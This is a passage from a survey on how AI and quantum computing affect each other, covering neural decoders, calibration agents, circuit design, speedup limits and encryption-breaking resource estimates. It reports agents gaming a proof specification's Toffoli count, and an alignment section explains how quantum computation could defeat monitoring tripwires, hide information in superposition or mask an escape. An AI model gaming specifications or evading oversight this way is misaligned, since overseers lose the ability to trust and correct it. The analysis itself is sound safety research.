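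In simulations with 0.15% noise, less than in today's superconducting chips, AlphaQubit 2 reached an error rate of 7.3 × 10^−11 per round at distance 23. This is close to the error rate of Libra, a slower, nearly optimal decoder, and much lower than that of the widely used program PyMatching. A smaller version takes less than a microsecond per round up to distance 11. Its error rate at that distance is 3.73 × 10^−6, about twice that of the full network but lower than those of the other equally fast decoders the team compared.

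T gates have to wait for each decoded result, so a decoder must return each result quickly as well as keep up with the average rate. AlphaQubit 2 can take up to 500 microseconds to return a result, which would limit a chain of T gates that depend on one another to about 2,000 per second. *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) describes a much faster loop, in which a small neural network on a programmable chip decoded in 124 nanoseconds and the whole cycle from measurement to correction took 550 nanoseconds. The live corrections worked about as well as decoding afterwards, but only for a distance-3 code. According to *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), developers of most neural decoders have pursued accuracy and overlooked speed.

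Better decoders can't reduce errors indefinitely, because the check results contain limited information, and AlphaQubit 2 already uses nearly all of it for the surface code. Decoding has more room to improve for *colour codes*, the family that includes the Steane code, because their fast decoders are inaccurate. The smaller AlphaQubit 2 decodes them in real time up to distance 9, while the fastest earlier decoder reached only distance 3.

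### Calibrating the machine

Calibration means choosing the analogue settings of a quantum computer, such as the frequency and strength of the pulses that operate on each qubit. The best settings drift as temperatures change and defects in the material shift, so experimenters regularly stop the machine to recalibrate it.

*Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025) describes a system that Google tested on a Willow chip. The system uses the rate at which each check signals an error to adjust more than a thousand settings. In each round, it tries a batch of slightly different settings and moves towards those that trigger fewer checks. On a chip that experts had already tuned, this lowered the logical error rate by about 20%. When the team deliberately made some settings drift, the error rate was 2.4 times steadier than with fixed settings, and 3.5 times steadier when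 the decoder adapted as well.

In a distance-5 code, the logical error rate scales with the cube of the physical error rate, so a 20% reduction in logical errors corresponds to about 7% fewer physical errors. The same physical improvement would reduce logical errors by about 62% in a distance-25 code. However, the system has so far learned from short runs that start afresh each time. During a long computation, it would have to try new settings on qubits that are in use, and some of those settings would be worse than the current ones.

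Language models can find the first settings for a new chip. In *Vibe Calibration* (2026), Xu, Han and colleagues gave an agent written procedures they had distilled from experts' work. The agent reads each measurement and either accepts a setting or chooses what to measure next. It characterised 108 qubits of a 112-qubit superconducting chip in 4.7 hours without human help. Experts took four to five times as long to characterise all 112. The qubits kept their energy as long as in the experts' measurements, but their phase lasted a median of 7.9 microseconds, compared with 14.4 in the experts' measurements. The agent had not tuned each qubit to the point where the qubit is least sensitive to disturbances, so it may have saved some of that time by working less thoroughly.

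In *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a similar agent to maintain a machine for 90 days. The agent completed more than 850 tasks, which the experimenters started and supervised. The study had no controlled comparison with ordinary operation, so it is unclear how much labour the agent saved.

### Designing codes

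In code design, a language model typically writes a program that generates a family of codes, and a fixed evaluator returns their properties. In *Multi-agent discovery of practical quantum LDPC codes*, Qian and Li (2026) searched for codes whose checks each involve only a few qubits. They scored each code by kd²/n, where n is the number of physical qubits that hold the data, k is the number of logical qubits and d is the distance. A surface code needs d² data qubits per logical qubit, so the score is the factor by which a code reduces the number of data qubits compared with surface codes of the same distance.

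One of the new codes stores 16 logical qubits in 288 data qubits at distance 18, which gives a score of 18. Surface codes would need 5,184 data qubits to do the same. But the best earlier code with equally simple checks scored up to 17.78, so the AI may have improved on it by as little as 1%. Most of the reduction in qubits comes from types of code that people had already discovered. Among codes with the simplest checks in the search, the agents' best proven score was 14.29, below the existing record of 15.25.

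Qian and Li tested their codes on simulated noise that caused no errors in the checks. *OmniQEC* (2026) presents an AI system that accounts for errors in the checks by minimising the error rate of the complete circuit.

A search assisted by a language model also contributed to a much-discussed design for a quantum computer that could break encryption. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a code with 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits, or 28 logical qubits per hundred data qubits. Earlier designs based on small blocks had about four per hundred. The denser codes are a main reason the machine would need so few atoms, but they are only partly due to AI because the search also used conventional heuristics.

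### Finding cheaper circuits and new algorithms

AI agents are good at improving programs when they can test each version quickly. Quantum programs are hard to test because the machines to run them don't exist yet, and a classical computer can't check a general circuit with more than about 40 qubits. Researchers have found two ways around this.

One is to restrict the search to circuits that turn each string of 0s and 1s into a single other string. An ordinary program can simulate such a circuit even if it has 100 million gates. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to improve a circuit of this kind for arithmetic on elliptic curves. More than 100 people took part, most of them without a background in quantum computing. Using AI coding agents, they roughly halved the number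 of *Toffoli gates*, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1 and require a lot of resources on error-corrected machines. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) applied agents to three other problems with fast exact checks and reduced the resources needed by up to 73%.

The other way is to prove that a circuit works. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, gave teams of Gemini 4 agents specifications in the proof-checking language Lean. Each specification has gaps for the circuit, its cost and the proofs that both are right. The agents fill the gaps, and a separate program checks the result. For the following tasks, the cost is the number of logical qubits times the number of T gates:

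| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function, used to prepare quantum states | over 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | over 290-fold |
| Slowing of a helium nucleus in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8-fold |
| Light-driven motion in a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2-fold |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5-fold |

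The arcsine result looks the most impressive, but its baseline dates from 2018. The agents achieved most of the saving with circuits that a classical program could test, and formal proof added only the last 11%.

The fusion result depends more on a new idea. The earlier circuit had to allow for every arrangement of the electrons, including ones that physics forbids. The agents' circuit moves the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space, where at most two can occupy the same point, and uses this limit to reduce the number of steps 12.8-fold. Each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates, but the circuit needs fewer logical qubits, 4,338 instead of 5,650.

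These circuits are still far too large for the first fault-tolerant machines, which should be able to run about a million operations. Even the enzyme calculation needs around a billion T gates, and the fusion circuit has about 10^11. The fusion circuit also has to run 500 times, which would take about 20 months at one T gate per microsecond, compared with 15 years for the earlier version.

A checked proof also guarantees only that the result meets its specification. In one case, agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates instead of improving the circuit, and the researchers had to close the loophole. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the parts that Lean can check from the problem descriptions that people still have to review.

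Most of these results are versions of known algorithms that need fewer resources. The closest to a new algorithm is a parallel form of Grover's search, found by Shirobokov and colleagues' agents, which finds all marked items in up to 2.57 times fewer rounds than the best published method. In *Automated near-term quantum algorithm discovery for molecular ground states*, Finger, Rapp and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve circuits for three molecules, including water. These circuits need fewer resources than other methods for today's machines, but classical computers can already handle molecules this small. The AI model's proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows what quantum algorithms cannot do, so it did not reduce any qubit or gate counts.

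### AI as a competitor

The quantum state of a molecule has an amplitude for every arrangement of its electrons among the available orbitals, and there are usually far too many arrangements to list. A *neural quantum state* replaces the list with a neural network that takes one arrangement and returns its amplitude. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the energy of the resulting state as low as possible. No state can have less energy than the ground state, so a lower result is closer to the ground state's energy.

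Researchers have applied both a quantum processor and a neural network to the same model of an iron-sulfur cluster, a structure found in many proteins. The model has 54 electrons in 36 orbitals, which allows about 9 × 10^15 arrangements. The energies below are in hartrees, the usual unit in quantum chemistry. The first four come from Shirakawa, Robledo-Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop calculations of electronic structure on a quantum processor*, and the last from *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025).

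| Method | Energy |
|---|---|
| Hartree-Fock, a simple classical approximation | −326.547 |
| Samples from a quantum processor, with classical processing (earlier study) | −326.635 |
| Configuration interaction, a better classical approximation | −326.742 |
| Density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), the best established classical method here | −327.239 |
| Transformer network on classical computers | −327.2398 ± 0.0007 |

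The quantum result is about 0.6 hartrees above the best classical results. Chemists usually aim for errors below about 0.0016 hartrees, and this gap is almost 400 times that. The neural network matched DMRG within its statistical uncertainty, but DMRG had already solved this case without AI.

Shirakawa and colleagues improved on the earlier quantum result by connecting an IBM processor to all 152,064 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer. They describe the accuracy as comparable to some classical approximations and do not claim a quantum advantage. All of this concerns today's noisy machines. A fault-tolerant computer would use a different algorithm with controllable errors, as in the enzyme calculation above. That enzyme remains a good target for quantum computers because common classical approximations disagree about the order of its energy levels.

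The two approaches can also work together. *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026) uses a transformer to refine samples from the Chinese quantum processor Zuchongzhi 3.1. The combination reached the accuracy chemists want on a two-iron cluster, and the paper extends it to an eight-iron cluster that takes 146 qubits. A similar network had already handled the four-iron cluster without a quantum computer, so it is hard to tell how much the quantum samples contribute.

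AI is also finding better classical algorithms for problems outside chemistry. Shirobokov and colleagues cite two AI-generated papers from October 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic with its model Claude, that refute the *exponential time hypothesis*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, and Grover's quantum search takes about 2^(n/2). The new classical algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, so on large enough problems it needs fewer steps than a plain Grover search, even ignoring the quantum computer's overhead. Such problems may be too large to matter in practice, and a quantum computer might speed up the new algorithm too.

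### Do the two technologies accelerate each other?

Tomašev and colleagues hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which AI improves quantum computers and quantum computers improve AI, though they describe many of the long-term effects as speculative. For such a cycle to keep accelerating, gains have to pass through every link:

| Link | Evidence by late 2026 | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves decoding and calibration | Measurements on real chips | The best possible decoding, and how fast the machine produces data |
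| AI finds better codes and circuits | Proofs and simulations | Mathematical lower bounds, and machines too small to run the results |
| Better designs lead to useful machines sooner | No measurement of the time saved | Fabrication, cooling, lasers and experiments |
| Quantum computers improve AI | Experiments on specially constructed tasks | Few, slow and specialised quantum results |
| The improved AI designs better quantum computers | None | AI that is better at chemistry may be no better at designing circuits |

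The first two links don't depend on the others. The language models that design codes and circuits were trained on text and program code, and AlphaQubit 2 was trained mostly on classical simulations. AI could therefore keep speeding up quantum computing for years without quantum computing improving AI in return.

Materials research would be the most direct way to close the loop. Tomašev and colleagues point out that superconducting qubits are degraded by tiny defects whose origin is still disputed. Better simulations of these materials, perhaps run with a quantum computer's help, could lead to manufacturing changes that improve the qubits, though nobody has demonstrated this.

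Physical work is the slowest part. A new superconducting chip must be fabricated and cooled before anyone can test it, and no two of its qubits come out identical. Suppose a new generation of chips takes three months from design to first results. Reducing the initial calibration from about 21 hours to 4.7, as Xu and colleagues' agent did, would shorten that by less than 1%. Faster calibration matters more once a machine is finished, because it leaves more time for computing.

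Neutral-atom machines have the same gap between design and construction. The design by Cain and colleagues needs around 10,000 atoms. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but they did not compute with them. Accurate two-qubit operations have been performed only in regions of a few hundred atoms. The design also assumes one round of checks per millisecond, while a recent experiment needed several milliseconds per round. AI can help plan this work, but people still have to build stronger lasers and faster detectors and make them work together.

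The claim that progress will accelerate without limit also conflicts with known mathematics, because even the best possible decoder leaves some errors and Grover's search is already close to optimal. Improvements in codes and circuits can multiply one another for a while, but many can be made only once. If a strong feedback loop existed, the machines should improve at an increasing rate. A lasting drop in the time needed to double the size of the circuits they can run would therefore be better evidence of such a loop than another theoretical circuit design that needs fewer resources.

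## How far quantum hardware could move AI capabilities

A quantum speedup for one operation helps AI only in proportion to that operation's share of the total work. If quantum hardware eliminated a tenth of the work in a training run, the gain would equal about three weeks of ordinary progress in training methods. A large effect would require a quantum method for the operation that takes up most of the work, a new kind of model, or scientific data that classical computers cannot produce.

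### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation leaves the rest as slow as before. If a share f of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole computation becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a quantum computer instantly did the work that takes up a tenth of a training run. A 100-day run would then take 90 days, making it 1/0.9 = 1.11 times faster. Doing that work only ten times faster would already make the run 1.10 times faster, so perfect hardware would add little more.

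Even a tenth is a generous assumption, because Gundlach and colleagues found no major deep learning operation worth moving to a quantum computer at the present overhead. That leaves smaller tasks, such as selecting training data.

### Three weeks of ordinary progress

Developers find better training methods every year, which lowers the computing power needed for a given level of performance. To estimate how quickly this happens, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods, 2.7 times as much computing power added about 0.17 units on average. Better methods added about 0.30 units a year to the leading models. To match that yearly gain through computing power alone, a developer would need about six times as much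 (e^(0.297/0.168)).

At a sixfold gain per year, methods improve by a factor of 1.11 in about three weeks. The estimate is very uncertain, since the three Llama families together allow anything from no gain to a 50-fold gain per year. The table therefore includes a slow and a fast case:

| Share of the run that becomes free | Speedup | Equivalent progress at 6-fold a year | At 2-fold a year | At 50-fold a year |
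|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 days |
| 50% | 2 | 5 months | 1 year | 2 months |
| 90% | 10 | 15 months | 3.3 years | 7 months |
| 99% | 100 | 2.6 years | 6.6 years | 14 months |

Better methods and more computing power together improved the leading models by 0.55 units a year. An 11% increase in computing power adds only 0.018 units, or about 12 days of this progress.

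AI development has probably sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) measures how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training. This error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, though broader measures of capability have not accelerated as much. The evaluation organisation METR studied AI R&D at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's result as a doubling of the earlier pace, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If training methods now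 improve twice as fast, saving a tenth of a training run's computation is equivalent to about 11 days of that improvement.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also credits rapid progress in algorithms for the efficiency of the company's models. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that his colleague Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms but still considers computing power an important foundation of AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's figures showing that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It also reports that three earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally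 good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Much of the difference came from later reinforcement learning, which a quantum method that sped up only pretraining would not have affected.

The comparison with a single run leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments to test new methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power of 0.45. If quantum hardware made every experiment 1.11 times faster as well, progress would speed up by a factor of 1.11^0.45, or about 5%. That would add about two and a half weeks of progress every year, whereas the gain on the training run comes only once. The exponents are rough assumptions, but a lasting gain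 in computing power is clearly worth more than its effect on one run.

### What a large effect would require

The table shows that a quantum computer would have to take over most of a training run to advance AI by more than a year. This would require either a quantum method for matrix multiplication or a way to train without matrix multiplication. For a model as wide as Llama 3, a quantum method that returns the full product can save at most a factor of about 16,000, so the overhead would have to fall from 10^13 to below about 16,000.

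Such a method would probably bring slow improvement, because a developer who switches right at the advantage threshold gains nothing at first. The advantage then grows as the hardware improves and manufacturers build more of it. A jump is possible if someone discovers a much better algorithm once large quantum computers are in use. AI systems have found many unexpected algorithms in 2026, which makes such a discovery more plausible than before, but they cannot raise the maximum saving on a full matrix product.

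A new kind of model is more likely to cause a jump. If large quantum neural networks captured important patterns that classical networks miss, developers might find out within a few training runs on the first machines big enough for them. But even important new methods can cause only a small departure from a long-term trend. Ho and colleagues tested a forecast based on data up to September 2024, just before developers released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The forecast only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

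Data from quantum simulations would improve AI mainly in chemistry and materials science, and slowly, because each accurate result takes hours or days of machine time. Progress on a particular problem could still be sudden, for instance if a few results corrected a systematic error in a model of catalysts. General abilities such as writing or programming would benefit only indirectly, for example if better materials led to better computer chips.

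### The abilities that Spiropulu and Neven expect

In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) make the most ambitious forecast. They expect AI with access to quantum computers to gain abilities that purely classical AI cannot have. Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, co-founded a quantum networking company.

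| Expected ability | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems that are too hard for classical computers | Shor's factoring algorithm; optimisation methods that need quadratically or sometimes exponentially fewer steps | Savings beyond quadratic are established only for very specific optimisation problems |
| Simulating nature to produce training data | A calculation on Google's Willow chip of how information spreads in a quantum system; related work on the shapes of small organic molecules | Extension from small molecules to proteins |
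| More precise sensing | Experiments on learning from quantum states; prototype dark-matter sensors read out with qubits | Entangled sensors, and a way to move their states into a quantum computer |
| Coordination without communication | Studies of bridge, blackjack and share trading in which the players share entangled qubits | Practical networks for distributing entanglement |
| Processing large data sets with less memory or communication | Quantum oracle sketching; proofs for graph problems and for training across several data centres | Evidence of a benefit for large AI systems |
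| Training neural networks with far fewer steps | An algorithm from 2021 by Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd | Large-scale quantum random access memory (QRAM) |
| Beating classical AI at chess or Go | Progress in quantum optimisation | Any demonstration |
| Expanding human consciousness | A hypothesis that superpositions give rise to conscious experience; unpublished data on xenon as an anaesthetic | Confirmation of the data, and a working link between a brain and a quantum computer |

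The evidence that AI needs a quantum computer is strongest for simulation and sensing, where the problem itself is quantum. For factoring, the evidence is that nobody has found a fast classical method in about fifty years. This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker now that AI systems have begun to overturn established beliefs about what classical algorithms can do.

Faster training would matter most to today's AI developers. Spiropulu and Neven compare the steps needed to train a network with n weights on n examples. Classical training takes about t × n² steps for t passes through the data, while the quantum algorithm takes about n + t × log n. With a trillion weights, a trillion examples and a single pass, this is 10^24 steps against 10^12. Even with a working QRAM, the overhead of 10^13 would make the quantum method about ten times as expensive. The first n steps load the data, which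 developers could reuse, so the method would break even after about ten networks. But the formula leaves out reading the trained weights, which takes at least another n steps for each network, so the quantum method would never break even at this size and overhead. Developers could avoid the readout by keeping the network on the quantum computer, but then every prediction would need a quantum computer.

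The hypothesis about consciousness has the least bearing on AI capabilities. Neven and several co-authors proposed it in 2024 and suggested testing whether xenon isotopes differ in anaesthetic strength. Spiropulu and Neven report early signs that they do. Even if other laboratories confirm this, the result would not show that a quantum computer is conscious or that consciousness would make an AI system more capable.

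Spiropulu and Neven also argue that because the laws of physics determine which computations are possible, the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful kind that physics allows. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by its hundredth birthday, around 2050 by their count. Their argument is a reason to expect advanced AI systems to use quantum computers somewhere. It does not show how much of the computation quantum computers would do, because an operation that physics allows can still require too many resources to be practical.

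Their forecast also depends on how they read the history of AI. They credit the recent boom mainly to faster hardware and larger data sets, and regard the learning algorithms as largely unchanged. If hardware drives progress, new hardware is the obvious next step once chips run into limits of cost and energy. Kaplan gives algorithms a much larger role, at least in recent years. If he is right, developers have a cheaper way to keep improving their models, and quantum hardware has to compete with it.

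### Forecasts for the next decade

*How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, is more cautious. It presents its authors' opinions, not the OECD's official position. They expect quantum computers to help mainly by reducing the energy that AI needs and by improving performance in areas such as optimisation and pattern recognition, but they add that the energy saving has not been demonstrated at scale. Amdahl's law also applies to energy, so a quantum computer that took over the work responsible for a tenth of a run's electricity use could save at most 10% of the total.

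The post lists three obstacles. Moving classical data in and out of a quantum computer is slow, an advantage over well-optimised classical programs is hard to demonstrate, and nobody knows exactly what hardware quantum machine learning would need. Experts therefore do not expect widespread commercial use within the next decade. The post gives a more optimistic view of *quantum-inspired* methods, which use mathematics from quantum physics but run on ordinary computers. In some studies, one of these methods, tensor-network compression, reduced a model's memory and computing needs by a factor of 10 to 100, often with a modest loss of accuracy. Because these gains do not require quantum hardware, they are not evidence that quantum computers will help.

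Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that no large-scale business use of AI will run on quantum hardware by 2028. It expects that through 2030, fault-tolerant machines will have too few logical qubits for economically viable AI. Gartner also says that companies selling "quantum AI" usually mean quantum-inspired software or experiments in which a small quantum circuit assists a classical program. It advises firms to keep separate budgets for quantum research and AI, and to decide in advance what result would end a quantum trial.

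Gartner has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells advice to executives and technology companies, and its announcement promotes a client report and a series of conferences. Its more sweeping statements deserve caution, but its prediction for 2028 is safe. IBM and Quantinuum do not plan to have their first fully fault-tolerant machines until 2029, and those machines would be far too small for large AI workloads.

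These forecasts could all be right because they cover different periods. Gartner's runs to 2030, the OECD post covers about the next ten years, and Spiropulu and Neven allow about 25. They disagree mainly about whether quantum computers will later become a general part of AI or remain specialised tools, which depends mostly on algorithms nobody has found yet.

### Consequences for AI alignment

*AI alignment* is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Sevilla and Moreno (2019) conclude in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research* that quantum computing is unlikely to matter for most of this work, though they call their analysis exploratory.

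Sevilla and Moreno treated a quantum computer as a black box that does what a classical computer could also do, but up to exponentially faster. Much alignment research concerns *incentive design*, which means building a system so that its goals lead it to behave safely. They would not call a design safe on any hardware if its safety depended on the system being unable to obtain exponentially more computing power, so researchers working on incentive design can ignore whether the hardware is quantum. Sevilla and Moreno also thought the main obstacle in alignment was stating the problem precisely. Quantum computing had sped up solutions to well-defined problems, but they knew of no case in which it had helped anyone define one.

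They do see a danger in a *compute overhang*, a surplus of computing power that suddenly makes known but previously impractical methods usable. Developers might then find capable systems by brute-force search without understanding how they work. Given the overheads calculated so far, quantum hardware is unlikely to create such a surplus for neural networks soon.

The black-box argument does not cover *active oversight*, in which people or programs monitor a running system and stop it if something looks wrong. Developers can record every number inside a classical neural network while it runs, but measuring a quantum computer partway through a computation disturbs its state. The number of repetitions needed to reconstruct an arbitrary state grows exponentially with the number of qubits. A *tripwire*, an alarm that goes off when a system tries to cheat, may therefore fail if it needs to read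 the system's internal state. Sevilla and Moreno add that a classical system that encrypts its computations unnecessarily would look suspicious, while a quantum system could hide information in a superposition as part of a legitimate computation.

This opacity is limited, because a developer who knows the circuit and its input can run it again, stop it at any point and test for a particular property. Sevilla and Moreno suggest adding a qubit that changes to 1 in any branch of the superposition where the system does something forbidden, then checking whether that qubit has any amplitude on 1. If one branch in 2^40 is affected and all have equal weight, ordinary measurement would need about a trillion runs to find it, while *amplitude estimation*, a relative of Grover's search, would need about a million repetitions of the circuit. Defining what counts as forbidden is harder, and it is just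 as difficult for classical systems.

A quantum computer also does not confine the AI system that runs on it. The system can still send signals to the outside world, although any signal makes part of the quantum state classical and so destroys some superposition. An overseer can't reliably detect an escape by looking for this change, because the overseer's own measurement has the same effect and part of the state may have been classical already.

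Quantum computers could also help the overseer. An overseer with sole access to one could check some results that the AI system could not calculate for itself, or base rewards on a quantum process that the system could not predict. Sevilla and Moreno doubt that developers could reliably keep an AI system away from quantum computers. Their concern is more practical now that companies sell cloud access to these machines and AI agents can use online services, although today's quantum computers are too small for this to matter.

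Active oversight has become more important since 2019. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic now proposes limits on AI development that depend partly on whether a model can evade monitoring. The problems Sevilla and Moreno treated as exceptions would therefore be serious if an AI system did its main reasoning on a quantum computer. Given the overhead, it is more likely that a classical model would send occasional calculations to a quantum computer, much as it might use a search engine. An overseer could then record every request and answer, and inspect the model itself as before.

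In *Quantum of Wisdom*, the philosophers Allen and Karlan are more worried about quantum computing than those who think it changes little. They consider a case in which a self-driving car controlled by a quantum computer kills someone. Investigators might be unable to recover the state that led to the crash. With a log of the circuit and its classical inputs, they could repeat the computation and estimate how often it led to the fatal decision, but they couldn't find out what happened inside that particular run. If the input came from a quantum sensor, even repeating the computation might be impossible.

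Allen and Karlan's concern about testing is harder to answer. They argue that people, including non-experts, learn to use a technology safely by trying it at its limits. Quantum computers will be scarce and expensive, and a classical simulator cannot reproduce a large one at full speed. A quantum AI system could therefore go into use after much less outside testing than a classical one. They also mention the lack of robust error correction. The 2026 experiments have begun to provide it, but fewer hardware errors would not give more people access to the machines.

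## Breaking encryption

Breaking encryption is the only social consequence of quantum computing for which researchers already know the algorithm, the targets and the remedy. Breaking a real key with Shor's algorithm would still take a far larger quantum computer than any that exists, but estimates of the required size have fallen almost a thousandfold since 2019. In 2026, AI systems on ordinary computers also found weaknesses in encryption now in use, which made replacing it more urgent even before a quantum computer could break it.

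### Factoring by finding a period

Banks, websites and messaging apps rely on *public-key cryptography*. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can calculate the private key. The product is usually 2,048 bits long, or 617 digits.

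Shor's algorithm turns factoring into finding the period of a sequence. To factor 15, choose a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divide its powers by 15. The remainders are:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 7^x | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 |

The remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15 repeat every four steps, so 7^4 − 1 is a multiple of 15. It equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must contain one of 15's prime factors. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. Some choices other than 7 fail, such as 14. Its remainders repeat every two steps, but 14 + 1 is itself a multiple of 15, so the user has to try another number. For a product of two odd primes, at least half of the choices work.

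For an RSA key the period usually has hundreds of digits, so nobody can find it by listing remainders. A quantum computer finds it through interference. With four qubits for x, the steps are:

1. Prepare an equal superposition of all x from 0 to 15 and calculate the remainder of 7^x in a second register.
2. Measure the second register. If it reads 4, only x = 2, 6, 10 and 14 remain. Measuring x now would give one of these at random and reveal nothing about their spacing.
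3. Apply the *quantum Fourier transform*, which sends each x to every outcome k from 0 to 15 and turns its amplitude by xk/16 of a full circle. For k = 4, the turns are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 circles. These all point the same way, so the contributions add up. For k = 1, they are a quarter of a circle apart and cancel.
4. Measure k. Only 0, 4, 8 and 12 are possible. The results 4 and 12 give the fractions 1/4 and 3/4, whose denominator is the period. After a 0 or an 8, the computer has to start again.

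A quantum computer can break elliptic-curve cryptography with a similar search. The private key is the number of times one has to add a fixed point on a curve to itself to reach the public point. The best known classical attacks on elliptic curves are slower than those on RSA, so 256-bit keys have been enough. These short keys make elliptic curves easier than RSA for a quantum computer to break.

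Shor's algorithm is not known to break ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one secret key, because these ciphers have no known period for it to find. Grover's search would need about 1.4 × 10^19 evaluations in sequence to find a 128-bit key, which would take about 460,000 years at a million per second. But two computers usually agree on their AES key using a public-key method, so an attacker who breaks that method can get the key and read the whole conversation.

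### How the estimates fell

In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå published the standard estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break RSA, and Gidney revised it in 2025. Three papers from 2026 go further: *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* and, most recently, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues).

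| Estimate | Target | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 0.1% error, links between neighbours only | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | The same | under 1 million | about 5 days |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | 0.1% error, long-range links | under 100,000 | 1 month |
| Google, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 0.1% error, surface code | under 500,000 | minutes |
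| Pappalardo, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| Pappalardo, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | The same | 29,588 | 1 hour |

According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), the standard estimates also assume one round of error checks per microsecond. Superconducting chips already reach that speed, but the error rate on Google's Willow chip is about three times the rate the estimates assume.

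Gidney assumed the same hardware as before, so the 20-fold reduction in qubits came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. One improvement uses fewer logical qubits by calculating with many small remainders instead of one 2,048-bit number and keeping only an approximate result. But the smaller machine runs 15 times longer, so the requirement in qubits multiplied by time fell only from 6.7 million qubit-days to at most 5 million.

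The Pinnacle design uses denser codes and can finish in a week with 139,000 qubits or in a day with 400,000. However, each qubit needs links to ten others, some far away on the chip. Google's team argues that such a device could be harder to build than a larger one with simpler wiring, and that the codes still lack efficient decoders.

Long-range links are easier with atoms because atoms can be moved, and Cain and colleagues' design needs only about 10,000 of them. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and uses the ordinary surface code. As of May, according to the paper, nobody had demonstrated even the most basic operations in the denser codes. Atoms also have the disadvantage of slow error checks. At a thousand rounds of checks per second, the Pinnacle design needs 12 million qubits to break a key in a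 week, even with a physical error rate of only 0.01%.

*Cat qubits*, which the French company Alice & Bob is developing, are superconducting circuits designed to suffer almost no bit flips, so the code has to correct only phase flips. Most of the team behind the October estimate works for the company. The machine in that estimate would need an average of 9.6 runs of almost eight hours each. Doubling the rate of phase flips would increase the number of qubits by only 14%. The assumption about bit flips is much more demanding, since each qubit would have to go about 100 years without one, far longer than anyone has measured. If bit flips happened about once an hour, the machine would need around 45,000 qubits.

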